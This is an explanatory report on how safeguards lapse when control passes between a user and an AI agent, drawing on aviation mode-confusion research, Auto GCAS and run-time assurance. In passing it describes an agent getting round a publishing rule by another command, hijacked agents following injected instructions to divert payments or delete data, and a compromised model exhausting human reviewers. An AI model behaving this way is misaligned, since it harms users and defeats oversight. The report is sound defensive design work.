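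| Safeguard | Auto | Ask | Shared | User only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action classifier | On | Off | Off | Off |
| Approval prompt | Off | On | Off | Off |
| Sandbox | On | On | On | Off |
| Rule against publishing to the live site | On | On | On | On |
| Spending cap | On | On | On | Off |
| Changed-file check | Off | On | On | Off |

The changed-file check stops the agent from overwriting a file that someone has edited since the agent last read it. The designers left it out of Auto because they assumed nobody else would be editing. They switched off the classifier and the prompt in Shared because they assumed the user would be watching.

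The next table lists five harmful things the agent could do and the safeguards that cover each one. The sandbox is missing from the first row because it lets the agent change anything inside the project folder.

| Hazard | Auto | Ask | Shared | User only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes project files that someone needs | Classifier | Prompt | **Nothing** | Not possible |
| Sends private data to an outside server | Sandbox, classifier | Sandbox, prompt | Sandbox | Not possible |
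| Publishes untested code | Rule | Rule | Rule | Not possible |
| Runs up a large bill for rented servers | Cap | Cap | Cap | Not possible |
| Overwrites the user's recent edits | **Nothing** | Changed-file check | Changed-file check | Not possible |

Four modes give 4 × 3 = 12 changes:

| Change | Safeguards lost | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Auto to Ask | Classifier | None |
| Auto to Shared | Classifier | Deletion |
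| Auto to User only | Classifier, sandbox, cap | None |
| Ask to Auto | Prompt, changed-file check | Overwriting |
| Ask to Shared | Prompt | Deletion |
| Ask to User only | Prompt, sandbox, cap, changed-file check | None |
| Shared to Auto | Changed-file check | Overwriting |
| Shared to Ask | None | None |
| Shared to User only | Sandbox, cap, changed-file check | None |
| User only to Auto | None | None |
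| User only to Ask | None | None |
| User only to Shared | None | None |

Four changes open a gap, but the team has only two gaps to repair: deletion in Shared and overwriting in Auto. The overwriting gap is easy to miss because it appears when the user returns to the normal mode. For example, a user might correct a price list in Shared and hand back control, and the agent could then save its older copy over the correction.

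The number of safeguards lost is a poor guide to the danger. Switching from "Auto" to "User only" removes three safeguards and opens no gap, while switching from "Auto" to "Shared" removes one and leaves deletions unchecked. A full takeover removes the agent's hazards along with the safeguards against them, but in a partial takeover the agent keeps acting, so its hazards remain.

The formula can miss a gap, as the last three rows show. Someone who spends an hour editing files with the agent stopped and then returns to Auto has more work at risk than anyone else. But the formula shows no gap, because switching from User only to Auto removes no safeguard. User only had no safeguard against this hazard because the hazard couldn't occur while the agent was stopped.

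The team should therefore also look down each column of the hazard table for the word "Nothing". This is quicker because there are k columns to check instead of k(k − 1) changes, and it finds every gap that the formula would. The list of changes is still useful because it shows which interventions remove a protection the user had a moment ago and may still be relying on.

The example leaves out the user's own mistakes, such as typing the wrong deletion command, which would need their own rows. Real products also have many more modes. Claude Code's six permission modes allow 30 changes from one mode to another, and every on-off setting that affects a safeguard doubles the number of modes. Three such settings would make 48 modes and 2,256 changes, too many to check reliably by hand.

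### Design features that cause mode confusion

Aviation researchers ran into the same problem of scale in the 1990s. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleagues drew up a list of features to look for in a design. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, give the six categories:

- ambiguous interfaces
- inconsistent system behaviour
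- indirect mode transitions, in which the automation changes mode without a command from the operator
- lack of appropriate feedback
- operator authority limits, which restrict what the operator can do
- unintended side effects

When an intervention disables a safeguard, the loss is usually an unintended side effect. Limits on the operator matter too. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) warns that crews may expect a limit to be in force when it isn't, especially if it applies in most modes but not all.

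Rodriguez and colleagues tried the list on a realistic but partly invented flight management system. During a descent, if the aircraft was going too fast as it neared an altitude with a speed limit, the automation levelled it off by itself until the speed dropped. A message reported the excess speed, but the mode display stayed the same, so the pilot could not tell that the automation had changed modes.

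The group had learned from an earlier case study by Leveson and Everett Palmer that finding such faults requires both a specification of the software and a simple model of how the operator thinks the software behaves. A computer can then compare the two.

### An altitude limit that disappeared

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) made this comparison for a fault that Palmer had seen in a NASA simulator study. Twenty-two airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators, and one captain climbed straight through the assigned altitude.

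The crew had clearance to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 feet on the autopilot. This armed altitude capture, a function that would end the climb there. As the aircraft got close, the autopilot automatically switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed altitude capture, because the new mode would now end the climb.

A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to climb faster. This switched the autopilot from levelling off back to an ordinary climb, and with capture disarmed, the autopilot had no altitude at which to stop climbing. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet a minute. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and pressed the altitude hold button. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

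Capture had armed correctly, but the captain's adjustment then removed the limit while the autopilot kept climbing, so this was a partial takeover with a lost safeguard. The only sign was that a label on the mode display had gone blank, and nobody could have read that in a tenth of a second.

Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables: its vertical mode, which had four possible values, and whether capture was armed. A third variable recorded whether the pilot believed that the altitude limit was in force. Rushby assumed a plausible pilot, who thinks that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot turns it off. The belief is correct if the following statement is always true:

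pilot believes in the limit = (capture is armed OR the autopilot is levelling off)

A program called Murφ then tried the possible events in different orders, looking for any sequence that made the statement false. This technique is loosely called model checking. It took 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer to find one:

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed? | Limit in force? | Pilot believes in the limit? |
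|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

This is what happened in the simulator. Leveson and Palmer had found the same fault by examining a specification by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby added their repair, Murφ found a new fault. Pressing altitude hold during the climb now disarmed capture, although the pilot would expect it to stay armed.

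Rushby changed that part back, and Murφ found another problem. A pilot who pressed the capture button again during levelling-off would expect to cancel the limit, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button at that point, and Murφ then searched all seven remaining states without finding an error.

The new faults are the best reason to use the method. Two experts proposed a sensible repair and warned that it might disrupt other functions, but they did not report this particular fault. A team that moves an agent's classifier or rewrites its approval rules could easily make the same kind of mistake. The check takes a quarter of a second, so the team can run it after every change.

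Murφ can still miss surprises, though. Rushby's last repair changed the imaginary pilot as well as the autopilot, so both now treat the button as having no effect during levelling-off. A real pilot who didn't know this would still be surprised, and Murφ would not report an error.

Rushby also tested a forgetful pilot, whose belief could flip at any moment, and added a light that showed whether capture was armed. If the pilot checked the light before every action, Murφ found no errors. But the model treats checking the light and acting as a single step. In a real cockpit, the mode can change between the two, as it nearly did for the captain in the simulator.

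Rushby also acknowledges that the model might not match the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot, since its purpose was to demonstrate the method. It leaves out most of human thinking, including the effects of too many demands on a pilot's attention. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) later combined model checking with simulation to get the advantages of both.

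### Ways into a mode, and what the screen shows

A table of modes has one row for each change, but a system may have many routes from one mode to another. Joshi and colleagues examined an example specification of a flight guidance system, which calculates how an aircraft should pitch and roll to follow its course. One of its modes, roll hold, comes on by default when another mode turns off. The researchers began with 19 known ways of entering roll hold.

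To find the rest, they used the software to try to prove that no other route existed. The proof failed and exposed a missing route, which they added before trying again. They ended with 21 routes. People who knew the specification well had missed both additions, though neither was surprising in hindsight. For an agent, the missing routes might be an approval that also changes the mode, or an update to a company's settings mid-session.

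Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a related method that includes the display. They model the machine, the information its interface gives the user, and what the user has learned about the machine's behaviour, then run the models side by side. They look for situations where the user expects one mode and the machine is in another. They also look for mode changes that the user can trigger but has not learned about, and for changes that the user has learned to expect but that are not available.

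Suppose the shop's agent shows "manual" in both Ask and Shared, and the user has learned that "manual" means the agent asks before every command. That is true in Ask. But when the user types a command, the agent moves to Shared and the screen stays the same. The user still expects a prompt before the next deletion, but the agent won't ask. The user couldn't detect the change by watching the screen more closely.

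Joshi and colleagues also checked for this fault, and proved that any two different combinations of modes in their example produced different displays. They still found a hidden dependency. Pressing the flight director switch could turn the mode labels off, depending partly on the other pilot's flight director, whose status appeared only on that pilot's display. The researchers thought this dependency was probably harmless, but on Asiana 214, whether the autothrottle went back to controlling the speed depended on a similar pair of switches.

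As with the shop's agent, the number of bad transitions is a poor guide to how many repairs a team has to make. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, looked for sources of driver confusion and found 23 transitions for which the specification allowed more than one behaviour, all of which came from three ambiguities.

These methods suit AI agents because the software around the model, which decides whether a command needs a permission prompt or a classifier check, is ordinary code with a limited number of states. Nobody can list everything a language model might do, but a team can check that code thoroughly while assuming the model might generate any command at any time.

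### Tests to run on the agent itself

A model of the permission code may differ from the code itself, so the team also needs to test the product. The safest way is to run a copy of the system with worthless data and make the agent propose an action that a particular safeguard should stop, such as deleting a marked folder. The tester then steps in at different moments and checks whether the safeguard still stops the action.

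| Test | What the tester does | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt at each step | Steps in before, during and after every command in a task | A later command runs without a check that the table lists as active |
| Change mode during a pending check | Switches mode while the classifier is still reviewing a deletion | The deletion runs with neither a verdict nor a prompt |
| Hand back after altering the state | Edits a file, moves a folder or logs in to another account, then returns control | The agent acts on its old view of the files or the account |
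| Make a round trip | Goes from Auto to Shared and back | Auto has fewer safeguards than it had before |

Some of the interruptions should come just after a command finishes. For example, if the user takes over just after the agent has moved a folder, the user may be looking at an outdated list of files.

The round trip tests whether the active safeguards depend only on the current mode, which is an assumption behind the whole table. If they also depend on how the session reached that mode, the system has a mode missing from the table. As with the flight computers on AirAsia 8501, a protection may not come back after someone interrupts it.

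If a task has 20 commands and each is interrupted at three moments, every change of mode needs 60 runs. Nine of the 12 changes start while the agent is working, so they need 540 runs in total. Software can do these runs without a person, and should repeat them because a language model may propose different commands each time.

### What to log

Logs show what users do, including in situations the team didn't think to test. For each action, the log should record the mode, whether the person or the agent started it, how many actions the agent has taken since the last human input, and which safeguards ran. The safeguards themselves should write that last entry, because if the software just copies the settings into the log, a classifier that has silently crashed will look active.

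The team can then calculate the share of the agent's actions that ran with each safeguard off. Hospitals already do something similar when they measure how many infusions nurses run outside the drug library.

Suppose the shop's agent ran 1,000 commands in a week: 700 in Auto, 200 in Ask and 100 in Shared. The classifier was off for the 300 in Ask and Shared, or 30 percent. But the approval prompt covered the 200 in Ask, so only the 100 in Shared, or 10 percent, ran with nothing to catch a bad deletion. If six of those 100 were deletions, someone should read each one.

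The changed-file check was off for 70 percent of the commands. But the check matters only for commands that write to a file the user has recently edited, and there may have been three of those or none. The team can use a raw percentage to decide where to look, but it doesn't measure the risk.

### What ISO/IEC TS 8200 asks of control transfer

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) as guidance on letting people and other outside controllers intervene in AI systems. It defines a transfer of control as a change in who controls the system, in which one party takes over a set of "control points" and another releases them. Control points are the parts of the interface through which a party can control the system. The set being transferred need not include every control point, so a takeover can be partial.

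According to the specification, a transfer of control should ideally stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and interrupt the system and the person as little as possible. Designers should plan it carefully to remove or reduce uncertainty on both sides. The specification has separate clauses on engaging control, disengaging it and uncertainty during the transfer, and others on functional and non-functional testing.

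The specification's advice on system states would help a team build the table. Qualified people should be able to observe each state, for example through logs. Each state should last long enough to test and have defined operations for entering it. The specification also counts uncertain states as unsafe. On that reading, a team that can't tell which safeguards are on after a takeover should assume the system is unsafe until it finds out.

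ISO/IEC also point out that a system can operate exactly as specified and still be in an unsafe state. The shop's agent in Shared mode is an example, because it has no bug and does everything its designers intended.

The specification is less helpful for identifying the lost safeguard. It says that control is effective only if the side effects are acceptable, but describes side effects as changes to the system's environment or to the objects it works on. A classifier that stops running is a change inside the system, so a team following that description could omit it.

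The wording on where transfers can happen is also mild. An earlier project proposal, published by the British standards body BSI, said that designers "should" consider the exact points at which a transfer has to be possible, but the introduction to the published version says only that they "can".

### What none of these methods can find

The most serious omissions are hazards that nobody put on the list. Broader kinds of hazard analysis can help find them. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, adapt a method that looks at how people, software and organisations affect one another, so it can find causes that don't appear in the code. But the method still depends on what the analysts can imagine. For systems that use deep learning, ISO/IEC accept that there may always be states the designers have not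 identified.

A safeguard can also be on but not work. A table for the Lufthansa A321 would have correctly shown the stall protection as active throughout the descent, but the protection was relying on frozen sensors. In the example above, the approval prompt in Ask counts as full cover for deletions, although a tired user may approve the wrong one. A team could mark such cells as weak and give more attention to changes that replace a strong safeguard with a weak one, but it would need to measure how real users behave to know how weak each safeguard is.

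Finally, an agent may get around a safeguard that covers only the obvious route. The shop's rule against publishing might block the usual publishing command, but the agent could get the same result by copying files to the web server. The rule would be "On" in all four modes and would pass every test that used the usual command.

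## How can guardrails stay in force while control is shared?

An agent can get round a rule that blocks only the usual publishing command by using a different command. Switching commands does not help if the web server itself rejects unauthorised changes. The best place for a limit is therefore the point where an action takes effect, because every command has to pass through it, whether a person or the agent typed it.

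Anthropic built the web version of Claude Code this way. According to its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the agent works in a sandbox that never contains the credentials for the user's code repository. A separate program outside the sandbox holds them, and the agent cannot bypass it. This program checks each request, for example to confirm that it changes only the permitted branch of the code, then attaches the credentials and forwards it.

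The drawback of limits at the point of action is that designers have to find every route to what they are protecting. Anthropic points out that limits on files and network access depend on each other. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's private keys, and without file limits it could break out of the sandbox and reach the network anyway. These limits also take very little account of a command's purpose. A database can block the deletion of a table, but it can't distinguish a correct price from a wrong one.

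### The Simplex architecture

Engineers who build aircraft and robots call this approach run-time assurance. They check a controller's commands as it runs because they cannot prove in advance that it will never issue a dangerous one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a well-known version called the Simplex architecture, which combines a complex main controller that nobody has verified with a backup controller that can always produce a safe command. Normally the main controller's commands go straight through. When a monitor detects that the system is about to breach a safety limit, a switch gives control to the backup.

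Let R be the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. In state x, the main controller proposes a command u, and the monitor predicts the next state, f(x, u). The command goes through if f(x, u) is in R; otherwise, the backup acts instead. A system that starts in R therefore stays in R, because each step uses either a command that keeps it there or the backup, which keeps it there by definition.

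This argument holds whether a person or an AI agent proposes u, or the two take turns, so a change of control does not weaken the guarantee.

The guarantee depends on the measurement of x and the prediction f. If two sensors froze, as on Lufthansa 1829, a monitor could overrule a pilot who was right. The backup can also fail, and proving that it works can take a lot of effort. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, although they occasionally produced unsafe commands.

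For a software agent, the backup is usually a refusal, which leaves everything as it was. Refusing doesn't work if the agent is partway through a job that is only safe when complete. The backup then has to undo the steps already taken, as databases do when they cancel an unfinished transaction.

### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same idea with a human pilot as the main controller. It is for pilots who are about to fly an undamaged jet into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious.

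*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) describes software that repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if it began a recovery now, by rolling until its wings were level and then pulling up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The software compares this path with a stored digital map of the terrain ahead. If any part of the path touches the ground, the flight controls carry out the recovery and then return control to the pilot.

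Auto GCAS sends its recovery commands to the inner loop of the flight controls, which moves the control surfaces, and these commands can cancel the pilot's inputs. The system therefore works while the pilot flies by hand. Boeing's autothrottle wake-up also worked in manual flight, but not in every mode.

Auto GCAS has three requirements, in strict order: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. Its main purpose, preventing collisions, ranks last, so the system stays inactive if a recovery might endanger the aircraft or stop the pilot from doing the job. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) states the first requirement as a rule to manoeuvre only when reasonably certain that this will not make things worse. Separate integrity monitors check the system's components before a recovery begins, a precaution that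 would have been valuable for MCAS.

Because of that caution, Auto GCAS can be inactive when a pilot needs it. Whether it is active depends on the state of the equipment and the flight. Taking the controls does not turn it off, but pilots can override it or switch it off.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a 2016 rescue. A student pilot passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the jet fell from over three miles up to below 4,400 feet. The instructor, in another aircraft, called "recover" over the radio, but the student was unconscious and could not respond. With less than four seconds left, the jet rolled upright and climbed. The instructor did not know whether the student or the software had done this until they watched the cockpit video afterwards.

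Before the Air Force adopted the system, its researchers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. Published counts of rescues in service differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, and its *Auto GCAS* gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated the higher figures when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy will also begin installing it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

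These counts come from the system's developers, but they are fairly convincing. Auto GCAS waits until the last moment to act, so a pilot whose jet it recovers had very little time left to pull up unaided. Shapiro reports that the Air Force had expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service, and both counts have passed that. The counts leave out crashes that the system failed to prevent, so its success rate can't be calculated from them.

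### Checking an agent's actions outside the model

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a command, send an email or change a record. In 2025 and 2026, many researchers built gates that use ordinary software outside the language model to check each call. Hidden instructions in a web page may mislead the model, but the gate never treats the page as instructions.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared such gates with defences inside the prompt. They ran two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, through 156 attacks for each defence. Their strongest gate was task-bound, meaning it allowed only the actions the user's request needed.

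| Defence | What the figures count | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Model tried the attacker's action | 67% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | Model tried the attacker's action | 65% | 55% |
| Marking untrusted text, plus a detector | Model tried the attacker's action | 12% | 0% |
| Task-bound gate | Gate let the attacker's action through | 1.3% | 7.7% |

The models behind the gate still tried the attacker's action in 64 and 84 percent of the attacks, so the gate had many actions to block. On the larger model, marking the text and adding a detector worked better than the gate, which suggests that outside enforcement is not always the best defence. But these attacks were fixed in advance. Aljumaily and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted to the defences got past 12 recent ones, most of them more than 90 percent of the time, but a gate's rules do not get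 weaker when an attacker finds more persuasive wording.

A team's table of safeguards would list a gate as "On" even if its rules were badly written. The researchers had 33 versions of attacks that would do damage if they ran. A gate that only listed the permitted tools would have let 27 of them through. Simple checks on the details of each call, such as the recipient of an email, let 18 through, stricter checks let six through, and the task-bound gate let one through.

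*NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into gates. Its tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data. Without the gate, attacks on the banking tasks succeeded 46.5 percent of the time against one model and 44.1 percent against another. With the gate, none of the attacks that the benchmark counted as successes caused a harmful action to run. The same was true of tasks in the messaging app Slack, where the success rates without the gate were 70.5 and 59 percent. On the travel tasks, one attack caused a harmful action to run despite the gate against one model, and two did against the other.

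The benchmark's count missed some harm, though. Attackers still diverted payments to payees the user already knew, and in nine cases an agent carried out deletions that an attacker had ordered. Similar harms remained in simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, where an agent could put a false statement in a report it was allowed to write or a malicious link in an email it was allowed to send. Stricter checks on the form of a call don't help when the form is correct, so an agent still needs a classifier or a person to judge the content.

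Gates can also check whether a person really agreed to something by looking for the person's own confirmation, since an agent's statement that "the customer has agreed" is poor evidence. In tests for *LEANGUARD* (2026), which uses the proof checker Lean to verify its guardrails, 338 of the calls that broke the rules would have changed a record without the customer's confirmation.

These measures make an agent somewhat less useful. CaMeL, a 2025 design, works out the permitted steps from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. It completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system, according to Aljumaily and colleagues.

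### Who decides, and for how long

A person who takes over from an agent needs the right to decide what happens next, but rarely needs the agent's protections to stop. Software can store control and protections as separate settings, so that a takeover changes only who has control. Codex already does this in part, since its users can turn off approval prompts and keep the sandbox.

When control and safeguards are separate settings, an override changes less than people may expect. The classifier should block only the agent's commands and just warn the person about their own, because a refusal can do harm in an emergency. The separation fails if an approval can change both settings without the person noticing, as when it lets a command run outside the sandbox.

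When a limit has to be lifted, the exemption should cover one action on one target, and then expire. Naming the target matters because a command that is harmless on a test system can be disastrous on a live one. The gate can store the exact command, the file or database it applies to and a deadline, and delete the record after use. In a related approach, *AgentCap* (2026) forwards a tool call only if the agent holds a specific permission for it, called a capability.

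Narrow exemptions mean more requests, and a hijacked agent can exploit that by asking repeatedly. If a reviewer catches 90 percent of dangerous requests and never tires, the chance of approving at least one out of 25 is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 percent. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully compromised model with a human reviewer and no gate. The model got a severe action approved in 92.6 percent of runs with a tireless reviewer and in every run with a tired one. They assumed the reviewer's accuracy and tested no real people, but the arithmetic would apply to any imperfect reviewer.

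One proposal is an approval budget. Once it is used up, the software automatically denies further requests. With a budget of three, the chance in the example falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, but a legitimate fourth request has to wait.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises companies to set a time limit for answering approval requests, after which an unanswered request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default.

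### When a protection has to come off

A technician may have to run a machine with its guard open to clear a jam or adjust a tool. European law allows this, but only with substitutes for the missing guard. The rule is in section 1.2.5 of Annex III to the EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027. The 2006 directive that it replaces has essentially the same rule. When someone selects a mode that lets the machine run with a guard removed or a protective device disabled, the selector must at the same time:

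- disable all other modes
- allow dangerous functions only while the operator keeps holding a control
- allow them only in conditions of reduced risk, and prevent hazards from linked sequences
- prevent anyone from setting off a dangerous function through the machine's sensors, deliberately or by accident

If a machine cannot meet all four conditions, the selector must activate other measures that make the area safe to work in. The emergency stop takes priority over every mode.

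The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the protocols that govern physical safety. In the standard's reduced-speed manual mode, the point where the tool is mounted may move at no more than 250 mm a second, which gives a person half a metre away at least two seconds to move. The operator also has to hold an enabling switch in its middle position. The robot stops if the operator lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either.

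Under hold-to-run control, the exemption from a safeguard lasts only while the person holds the control. Reduced speed makes a missed danger less harmful and gives the person longer to react. Both measures slow the work, which gives technicians a reason to look for ways around them.

The same four conditions suit an agent whose classifier is wrong about nearly everything and has to be off for a while:

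| Condition for a machine | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Other modes are off | No automatic mode or scheduled task runs in the background |
| The operator holds a control | The agent runs one command for each key press |
| Risk is lower | The agent works on a copy, or changes at most 100 records at a time |
| Sensors cannot start a movement | A new email or changed file cannot start an action |

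A person can press a key forty times without reading, just as a technician can tape down a switch. The cap on records protects better because it limits the damage even if nobody is looking.

### During the change and on the screen

Some safeguards fail only while a system is switching modes. During a switch from mode m to mode n, the system should therefore keep the safeguards of both, S(m) ∪ S(n) in the safeguard table's notation. For example, if the user takes over while the classifier is reviewing a deletion, the deletion should stay blocked until the classifier clears it and the user approves it.

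For a few seconds, while both safeguards are active, the user may be prompted about something the classifier has already approved. The two safeguards can also require opposite actions, though this is more likely in an aircraft than in an agent, where waiting usually satisfies both. The designer also has to decide when the overlap ends. It is better to wait until no action from the old mode is pending than to use a timer, because a slow command may outlast the timer.

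The screen should then show which protection has lapsed and which actions it no longer covers. "Manual mode on" is much less informative than "Agent commands now run without the classifier". Auto GCAS goes further and shows the pilot when it is about to act. Two arrows on the display move towards each other as a collision gets closer and meet when the recovery begins. The 15 test pilots interviewed for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) said the arrows helped them anticipate the recovery.

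Notices are easy to add, but they are the weakest of these measures because they don't work if the person is looking elsewhere, as airline pilots often were after changing modes themselves. They are most useful for the few protections that have to lapse.

### Handing back

When the person returns control, the agent's information is out of date, so the software should do three things before the agent acts again. It should re-read whatever the agent is about to act on, such as files, folders, accounts and connections, and give the agent a list of what changed. It should cancel approvals the person gave before the takeover, because the situation may have changed since then. And it should restore every safeguard that was on before the takeover, without relying on the user to remember.

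The FDA advises that a device prompt the user about treatment given during manual control. This is a version of the first step, and a good one where software can't detect a change. The procedure adds a delay of a few seconds and some repeated approvals. A long takeover could produce a list of hundreds of changes, which neither the user nor the agent would handle well. The re-reading also misses anything the designers did not think to compare.

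### A database migration from start to finish

Suppose an agent is rehearsing on a test copy of an online shop's database before moving the customer records to a new table. It plans to copy the records, compare the totals and delete the old table. The developer in charge has already approved the deletion, which is harmless on a test copy.

The copying stops because some phone numbers are too long for the new column. The agent proposes a command to cut them short. While the classifier is still reviewing the command, the developer takes over the terminal.

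She runs two commands. One widens the column. The other connects to the live database and displays its longest phone number, to check whether the real migration will have the same problem, and it will. She forgets that the terminal is still connected to the live database and hands it back to the agent.

With a single manual-or-automatic switch and no other precautions, the agent carries on with its plan there. It copies the live records and then deletes the old table, using the approval she gave for the test copy. The shop's website still uses that table, so it goes down. Anyone who registered after the copying began loses their account.

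The next table shows what each design choice would do.

| Design choice | She takes over | She widens the column | She connects to the live database | She hands back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the database | Stays on | Allows the change | Allows reading, but no mass deletion by anyone | Refuses to delete the live table |
| Control separate from protection | She controls the terminal; the classifier stays on | Classifier has nothing to warn about | Classifier warns her that this is the live system | Classifier checks the agent's commands |
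| Approval for one action | The approved deletion applies only to the test copy | No effect | The approval does not apply here | The agent has to ask again |
| Both modes' safeguards during the change | The agent's command on phone numbers stays blocked | It is still blocked | It is still blocked | Classifier and approval prompt both cover the agent's first command |
| Notice on the screen | "Agent paused. Your own commands get warnings only." | No change | "LIVE DATABASE" | Lists what changed and which approvals have ended |
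| Hand-back routine | Saves the state of the session | Logs the command | Logs the command | Finds the new connection and asks whether to return to the test copy |

In practice, the question at hand-back would probably be enough. She would say yes, and the agent would continue the rehearsal. If the routine failed to compare connections, the agent would still need a new approval for the deletion. If she approved it without reading it, the database would reject the deletion. The shop would lose its table only after three mistakes, whether hers or the software's.

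The phone numbers have less protection. The agent's job is to edit records, so no limit in the database would stop it from cutting the numbers short. Only the classifier or the developer can catch that. The database limit also needs careful wording, because if it blocked only deleting tables, the agent could still empty the table one record at a time.

She has to read one warning and answer one question, and give a second approval when she wants the test table deleted. If she had needed to delete a live table herself, she would also have had to register an exemption for it, which might take a minute.

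### Do permanent guardrails make people switch everything off?

The strongest practical argument against guardrails that never lapse is that people will get tired of them and disable them all. The nurses who left their pumps' drug libraries and the Codex users who switched to full access are good evidence for this. The F-16 had the same problem before Auto GCAS. Its earlier systems only warned the pilot, and had to do so early enough for the pilot to react. Griffin and colleagues explain that warning this early produced so many needless alerts that pilots learned to ignore them.

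The designers of Auto GCAS therefore treated needless interruptions as something to measure. Test pilots flew towards the ground in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort, then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The system's "nuisance budget" was the time between the pilot's pull-up and the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground. A recovery within that time would not seem premature to a pilot.

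Lyons and colleagues interviewed fifteen test pilots who knew the system well, and the pilots trusted it mainly because of its lack of false alarms. These pilots are not typical users, and their answers do not show how often ordinary pilots switch the system off. Still, they came to accept it, though they had good reason to dislike a machine that takes the controls from them.

Guardrails can also let an agent read, draft and edit freely in a sandbox, and check its actions only before a step that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or deleting a live table. AWS similarly recommends letting low-risk, reversible actions run freely, notifying the operator when medium-risk ones run, and holding high-risk or irreversible ones for approval.

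Software can ask for approval less often without becoming less safe. In one simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a gate required approval for severe actions, and also for milder ones once the agent had read untrusted content. Raising the threshold for severe actions cut the requests from 0.56 to 0.38 per task without increasing average harm, because the gate was already blocking the severe actions. Adding more layers of defence, however, can easily annoy users while providing very little extra protection. When defences in the prompt were added to the same gate, the share of harmless tasks that the agent finished fell from 98 to 93 percent, and the worst attacker was not limited any further.

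Some people will want an off switch anyway, and Auto GCAS has one. An AI agent could have one too, provided the switch disables only one safeguard, activates substitute protections like those used when a machine guard is open, and automatically turns the safeguard back on.

A guardrail that nobody notices carries the opposite risk. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust Auto GCAS too much may fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool, although it was designed for pilots who fly as they did before. A developer who knows that the database will block a bad deletion may likewise let an agent work on live records that she would once have kept off limits.
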